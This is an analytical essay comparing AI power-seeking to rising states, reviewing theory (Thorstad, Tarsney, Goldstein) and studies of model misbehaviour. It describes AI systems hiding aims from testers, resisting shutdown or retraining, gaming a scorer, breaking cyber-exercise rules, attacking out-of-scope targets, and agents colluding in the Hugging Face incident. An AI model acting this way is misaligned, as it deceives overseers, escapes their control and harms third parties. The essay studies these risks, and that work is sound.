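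A shift in power can make such a deal impossible to keep. Suppose people would have a 90 percent chance of defeating an AI system this year but only a 10 percent chance next year. The two sides have resources worth 1 to divide each year, and a war this year would settle both years' shares and destroy a fifth of the total. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.44, and the system can expect 0.16. Both would do better under a deal that gave the system 0.2 each year, because over the two years people would get 1.6 and the system 0.4.

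But next year the system could expect 0.72 from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep its promise to accept 0.2. People can therefore count on at most 1 this year and 0.28 next year, a total of 1.28. They can expect 1.44 from war, so they have reason to attack now, although neither side's aims have changed. If the system expects the attack, it has reason to gain power quickly or strike first. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

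Goldstein thinks compromise would be especially hard over off-switches and self-improvement, because any agreement about them would shift power. A system that accepts an off-switch will be weaker in the next dispute, and one that people allow some self-improvement will be stronger. Sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous than gradual growth, which leaves time to bargain, so Goldstein proposes capping increases in capabilities.

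His argument applies only to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with people's, and can reason strategically. A much weaker system could do little harm, and a much stronger one would have little need to bargain. The argument also requires the system to have something to lose. Governments almost always want their states to survive, but an AI system need not fear death, and a developer could try to build one that is indifferent to being switched off. Even a system that doesn't fear death may resist shutdown, though, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

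### Concealed aims and growing subgoals

An AI system could have reason to hide what it wanted, as Hitler did while Germany was rearming. It would have such a reason if one of its aims survived training and its developer would remove that aim if they discovered it. To hide the aim, the system would also need to know when to behave well. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

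Developers can investigate an AI system far more thoroughly than foreign governments could investigate Hitler. They can put copies of it through thousands of staged situations, record everything it does and examine its internal workings. But people still understand little about how trained systems arrive at their plans, because the plans emerge from training and nobody writes them in advance. Goldstein adds that each side in a conflict has a reason to bluff about its strength, and that bluffing may work unusually well when capabilities are hard to measure.

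Drawn-in expansion requires no hidden aim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) discusses several subgoals that would help with almost any final goal, including survival, information, resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. For example, suppose a company tells an AI system to keep its website online. The system rents a backup server, then tries to get control of the account that pays for it so that nobody can cut the budget. Each step protects the previous one, much as Japan sought Manchuria partly to protect its position in Korea.

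A developer can stop this process by giving the task an end date or requiring a person to approve each new acquisition. The government in Tokyo had similar formal authority over the Kwantung Army but could not enforce it. A developer could have the same problem if a system started copies of itself, or gave work to other systems, faster than anyone could check.

### Status and changes of ruler

Status is the hardest of these causes to apply to AI systems. Leaders and citizens often care about their country's rank, but an AI system would care about its own only if training had produced that motive, for example by rewarding it for winning recognition. The arguments from Carlsmith, Goldstein and Tarsney don't require AI systems to care about status. Goldstein comes closest when he warns that people might in effect enslave AI systems and so give them a reason to rebel. He suggests letting them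 take part in democratic institutions, possibly as citizens, because this would give them a peaceful way to pursue their goals. That could work even if they didn't care about recognition.

Changes of ruler, such as Hitler's arrival in office in 1933, have a much closer parallel in AI, because developers often retrain and replace models. A new model may immediately take over its predecessor's customers, passwords and reputation, so the system's leverage can grow steadily even though the model using it keeps changing. People who trust a new model because the old one behaved well may be relying on evidence about a model that has been replaced.

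Developers have more control over this change than other governments had in 1933. They choose the successor, can test it before releasing it and can bring back the old model if something goes wrong. But a model that plans for the long term may have reason to resist retraining, because new goals would stop it from pursuing its present ones. It may also be able to influence its successor, since, according to Rendall and colleagues, AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering.

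The people who direct an AI system can also change. Rendall and colleagues expect that states seeking more international influence will commission the most powerful systems. If such a system starts pursuing more because a new government has told it to, the government's aims have grown rather than the system's.

### Whether capable systems seek power by default

Unlike rising states such as Imperial Germany, AI systems are designed and trained by people who can try to make them safe. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this difference gets too little weight in arguments that capable AI agents will seek power by default.

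Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power;
- they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Only the third claim is strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

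Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in 2021. They considered all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the situations an agent could reach. Shutdown is usually a single situation with nothing after it, while staying on leads to many others. Under most arrangements, the agent can therefore get the best reward only by staying on.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will go there, which would give designers an easy way to make AI systems safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

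In an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls the underlying problem "designer neutrality". The theorems make few assumptions about how people design AI systems, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most of these options are wrong, but that doesn't give us reason to expect a moderately decent person to choose a wrong one.

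Thorstad's evidence that designers will succeed is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a bad plan, but a system concealing its aims would give the same answer, just as a government concealing its aims would make peaceful speeches.

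Tarsney, replying to Thorstad's 2024 paper and to similar work by Dmitri Gallow, defends a limited version of the default claim. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. He argues that if we know only that an agent has some goals and pursues them rationally, it is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and more. The agent is almost certain to choose an option that widens its possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, and would accept some risk to get it.

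Tarsney also proves that this has limited use for prediction. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we often can't rank the options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith's analysis suggests the same, since the risk of failure does little to deter a system that is nearly certain to succeed.

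The two philosophers disagree less than they may seem to. Tarsney mainly defends the first of Thorstad's three claims and part of the second, and he says it is unclear whether aligning AI systems (giving them the goals people intend) will be hard. Thorstad mainly disputes the third claim. Tarsney's results assume that we know nothing about the agent's goals, but developers choose how to train a system and can learn something about the outcome. How far his results apply to a real system therefore depends on how well its training works.

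### Whether an AI system could be satiated

An AI system would be satiated, as Bismarck said Germany was, if it placed very little value on resources beyond a moderate amount. Thorstad mentions bounded utility, which limits how much an agent can value any outcome, as one way to prevent extreme trade-offs.

Suppose that a system values an amount of resources *r* at

*u* = *r* / (*r* + 1).

The system now has 9 units of resources, which are worth 0.9 to it. Having all the world's resources, say a million units, would be worth just under 1, and a failed attempt to seize them would leave it with nothing. It should therefore make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. A system that valued every unit equally would make the attempt if its chance of success were above about 1 in 110,000.

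Diminishing returns therefore restrain a system strongly when success is doubtful, but much less when success is certain, because even a nearly satisfied system would gain a little by taking everything. A developer could try to remove this incentive by making the system place no value on resources beyond a certain amount.

Even a system that is content with what it has may want to be more certain of keeping it. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system told to make at least one paperclip seizes resources so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Bismarck's wide diplomatic aims were similarly meant to secure what Germany already had. The number of systems matters too, since a million copies that each want a modest amount could together want a great deal.

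Limits on how much a system values people can also be dangerous. Thorstad discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the world into regions. The model's agent will strip a region of resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by neglecting that region. Suppose it could lose at most 10 by neglecting the region where people live. It will strip that region if it could gain 15 elsewhere, but has no reason to if it can gain no more than 8. Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region a large weight from the start.

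*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes another approach, "lexicographic" preferences, for systems meant to be both useful and easy to shut down. Such a system compares two options on its first priority and considers its second priority only if they tie. If the first priority is to avoid interfering with shutdown, no gain in usefulness could justify interference. But almost any action might slightly change the chance of interference, so a system that followed this ranking strictly might ignore usefulness altogether. Designers would probably have to treat very small differences as ties.

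### What good conduct under weak leverage shows

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a system would stay limited, meaning that it would not pursue more as its leverage grew. While its leverage is weak, a system of this type behaves well with probability 0.98. A system of the other type behaves well with probability 0.90, because it is hiding its aims, cannot yet achieve them or has not yet acquired them. After observing good conduct, the developer should raise the estimate to

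(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.72.

The table compares this with other evidence the developer might obtain. In the last three rows, the developer stages an easy opportunity to gain power, and the system declines it.

| Observation | Probability if the system would stay limited | Probability if it would not | Estimate, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct under weak leverage | 0.98 | 0.90 | 72% |
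| Bad conduct under weak leverage | 0.02 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Declines an opportunity that seems real | 0.95 | 0.30 | 88% |
| Declines, but the other type spots the test half the time | 0.95 | 0.60 | 79% |
| Declines, but the other type always spots the test | 0.95 | 0.90 | 71% |

Bad conduct is rarer than good conduct but much more informative, so a developer who dismisses it as a glitch discards some of the best evidence available. The staged test is useful only if the system believes it is a real opportunity. If systems of the second type always recognize the test, its result is slightly less informative than ordinary good conduct.

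Repeating the observation may not help much either. If each instance of good conduct were independent, fifty in a row would raise the estimate from 70 percent to more than 99. But suppose 90 percent of systems of the second type always behave well while their leverage is weak, and the rest misbehave at once. If the limited type is equally consistent, the developer learns no more from fifty observations than from one, and the estimate stays at 72 percent. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, much as states treat nuclear deterrence as permanently reliable because it has not yet failed.

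The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps observing the same model. Once the developer retrains or replaces the model, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. If a system would acquire new aims only after gaining leverage, even the best inspection beforehand would not find them, because they would not exist yet. The developer could increase the system's leverage in small steps and repeat the tests after each one, but this is safe only while people can still take that leverage away.

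## Tests of whether AI systems' aims change with capability or leverage

Some researchers compare models of different capability to see whether the stronger ones state or act on wider aims. Others vary one model's situation to see whether it behaves differently when it has more leverage. Models that differ in capability have usually been trained differently too, so comparing them is a little like comparing Germany in 1887 with Germany in 1937. Varying one model's situation is a closer test of the claim about rising states, but fewer studies do it.

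### What larger models say they prefer

The best-known early study is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues. They tested models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 154 sets of questions, most of them written by a language model. Larger models more often chose answers expressing a wish to gain resources or keep their current goals. Further training on human ratings made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid shutdown.

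These models differed mainly in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than most later comparisons do. But Perez and colleagues also found that larger models more often repeated a user's own opinions back to them. If a model's answers depend on who is asking, they are poor evidence of a lasting aim. A model also gives up nothing by choosing an answer about resources, just as Bülow gave up little by asking for a place in the sun.

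*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then checked whether their choices fitted a single ranking. No ranking fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent. Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their values.

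A system can have coherent preferences without having wide-ranging aims, since it could consistently rank a quiet life above everything else. Coherence still matters because a system needs some consistency to carry out a long plan, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue. It is also unclear how much of the measured coherence comes from the model and how much from the test. A forced choice hides indifference, and a more capable model may just read the questions more reliably. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that models' stated cultural preferences were highly unstable when the question format changed.

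### What more capable models do

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave instead of the preferences they state. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. They randomly varied 12 features of each situation across 23 models and 628,653 runs.

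Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing goals of its own. Examples are a threat to replace the model, or a conflict between its goals and those of the people in the scenario. The other six included the date and instructions about how to behave. To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much each improved their predictions of misbehaviour. If *A* is the improvement from the strategic features alone, *B* from the others alone and *C* from all twelve, the strategic share is

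(*A* − *B* + *C*) / (2*C*).

With improvements of 60, 50 and 100, for example, the share would be 55 percent. For most models, the share fell between 30 and 70 percent. It depends on which features the researchers chose, so its trend across models is more informative than its level.

The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, from GPT-4o and its contemporaries to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Strategic features did not become more or less important as capability rose. The clearest exception was goal conflict, which affected the more capable models more, though individual models varied a lot. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, says that stating a goal and introducing a conflict each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent.

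The exception is a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The newest Claude models almost always complied when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The study counts this as unsanctioned behaviour, although a careful human assistant might do the same.

AISI's tests also show no rise in cheating with capability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models sometimes broke the rules of cybersecurity exercises.

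| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models each had about as many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

By contrast, AISI found in a comparison published in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This could mean that Astra is more inclined to go beyond its task, or only that it is better at doing so.

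A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that success on its easy challenges rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra. As a hypothetical illustration, if both models attempted an out-of-scope attack in half of all runs and succeeded at those rates, Sol would complete one in 7 percent of runs (0.5 × 0.14) and Astra in 31.5 percent (0.5 × 0.63).

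Irregular's challenges are not AISI's simulations, so these success rates may not carry over. But they show that a large gap could come from ability alone, even if both models try equally often. Like a state that grows stronger without expanding its aims, Astra may just be better at reaching the aims it shares with Sol. Attempt rates for both models, including failed attempts, would help settle this.

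OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In one test, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to company figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a security vendor, complains that the launch announcement left out less favorable independent findings. Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different tests. Neither isolates the effect of capability, since OpenAI says it also changed Astra's training data and how it graded the model during training.

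Reports from ordinary use are even harder to interpret. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined more than 18,000 conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found nearly 700 incidents of scheming, and credible incidents became 4.9 times as common over the period. That increase may reflect more people using AI agents, giving them more access or posting their failures. The number of incidents needs to be compared with the number of opportunities to scheme, just as a state's annexations need to be compared with its opportunities to annex territory.

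### One model in different situations

Järviniemi and colleagues' study also bears on leverage, because they changed the situation while keeping the model the same. They varied whether misbehaviour would achieve its apparent purpose and whether people would review what the model did.

In Carlsmith's calculation, whether a system goes rogue depends largely on its chance of success. Models reasoning this way should have misbehaved much more often when misbehaviour would work, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that the chance of success had only a small effect. Human review had a large effect less often than goal conflict did, and its effect was not consistently in the expected direction. They take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the misbehaviour, and that the models responded more to whatever stood out in the story.

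The researchers are right to be cautious about this. They usually described goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs but gave subtler hints about whether an action would work, and they do not know whether the models thought it would. The Claude 4.5 models also often wrote that they seemed to be in a test. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so the team revised them until some appeared. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more useful than the rates of misbehaviour, which may not hold in ordinary use.

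The study also varied leverage only slightly. A model that can suppress one email has very little power, whether or not the suppression works, so its behavior there doesn't show how it would act if it ran a company's whole computer system.

Some models have gained more leverage than their testers intended. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because of a configuration error. The incidents are serious, but they provide little evidence about how a model acts when it knows it has more leverage, because Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

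In another case, AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the agents' task was to break into three simulated environments and retrieve a hidden string, and that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope. IT Brief UK reports that AISI described the agent as persistently pursuing the objective it had been given. AISI would have needed a second set of runs without internet access to learn whether the access changed the agents' aims or only what they could do.

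### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

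OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that were mistakenly impossible, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway and sought clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

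The agents seem mostly to have widened their reach to serve a narrow aim. They entered another company's systems for the sake of a test score, and each obstacle gave them a reason to go somewhere new, as in drawn-in expansion. The drop in activity at the end of the attack also fits this reading. It happened partly because many runs had finished and partly because the agents were finding nothing that helped with the scorer, which would have mattered less to a system that valued access for its own sake.

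Some of the agents' behavior fits less well. Some ran experiments whose results would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. They recognized in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical, but cited its value to the group. Nobody had told the agents to help one another, so they were pursuing something wider than their instructions.

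It is doubtful that this was a new aim. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", which training could have produced long before the agents had any peers to help. Some agents also recruited others that were low on budget and pressed them to run the risky experiments, so persuasion may explain part of that behaviour.

The 700 agents are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they ran on a small number of models, read the same messages and copied one another. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, a small fraction of those OpenAI launched.

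According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since proposed that a fuller inquiry examine questions including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances. Only the second question is about leverage, and investigators would have to rerun the agents under changed conditions to answer it.

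### Models in the role of rising powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose what to announce and what to do. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons scored 450.

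In several games, one side played a rising power and the other a declining one. The rising power escalated faster, and in every such game the models reasoned about acting before an opportunity closed. Payne counts this as strong support for power transition theory.

The games are much weaker evidence about the models' own aims, because the scenario supplied the motive. In one game Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The briefings also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable. Playing such a part well shows that a model has learned how rising powers are supposed to behave, which it could have picked up from its training data. The same model might well say that Germany wanted no more territory if it were asked to play Bismarck in 1887.

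The results also varied too much between models for the role alone to explain them. GPT-5.2 never went above 450 in its power transition games and lost all three. In games with a deadline, where its capabilities were the same, it chose actions as high as 950. Accidents built into the simulation twice raised its choices to 1,000. If rising power had been the main influence on GPT-5.2, it should have been most aggressive in the power transition games.

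In Payne's games, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing. No scenario seems to have required this. The pattern could matter if a government used such models as advisers, because people can follow a model's advice even when the model is only playing a part. Researchers could test whether being a rising power caused the escalation by repeating the games with the two sides' strength held level, or by keeping the shift in power and removing the line about a closing opportunity.

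### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would have to keep expense or penalties from affecting the system's choices. For example, experimenters could take an agent that keeps a company's accounts and randomly vary how much money it controls, how many copies of itself it can start and whether a person can reverse what it does. From time to time, they would also offer it something of no use for the accounts, such as extra computing power, access to other departments' files or a say in choosing its successor. Each offer would be free and carry no penalty.

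The agent gives up nothing by accepting an offer at any level of leverage, so it cannot become more willing to accept just because accepting requires less sacrifice. The experimenters would then remove the leverage and repeat the offers. The four explanations of state expansion imply different results.

| Explanation | Little leverage | Much leverage | After leverage is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
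| Affordable aims | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Concealed aims | Declines | Accepts once nobody can respond | Declines |
| New aims | Declines | Accepts | May go on accepting |
| Drawn-in expansion | Declines | Accepts what protects its earlier gains | Declines once there is nothing to protect |

A model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so a new aim would have to come from something the agent encountered during the task or from later training. Experimenters should therefore test long tasks as well as short ones, and repeat the tests after each round of training. To study capability separately, a developer could train models of several sizes on the same data, with the same safety training, and give each the same offers. Outsiders can't do this with current commercial models, because each new one differs from the last in many ways.

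The experimenters would need about 430 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 5 to 10 percent. That number is manageable, but runs in one setting tend to resemble each other, so they would also need a variety of settings, which is harder to get. Järviniemi and colleagues found that designing enough different settings was their biggest bottleneck.

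Such a test would still record only what the agent did, so an agent that declined an offer because it suspected it was being tested would look the same as one that had no use for the offer. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the same AISI team, argues that getting evidence about theories of misalignment requires modeling how AI systems make decisions. For the accounting agent, that would mean finding out what it believed about each offer.
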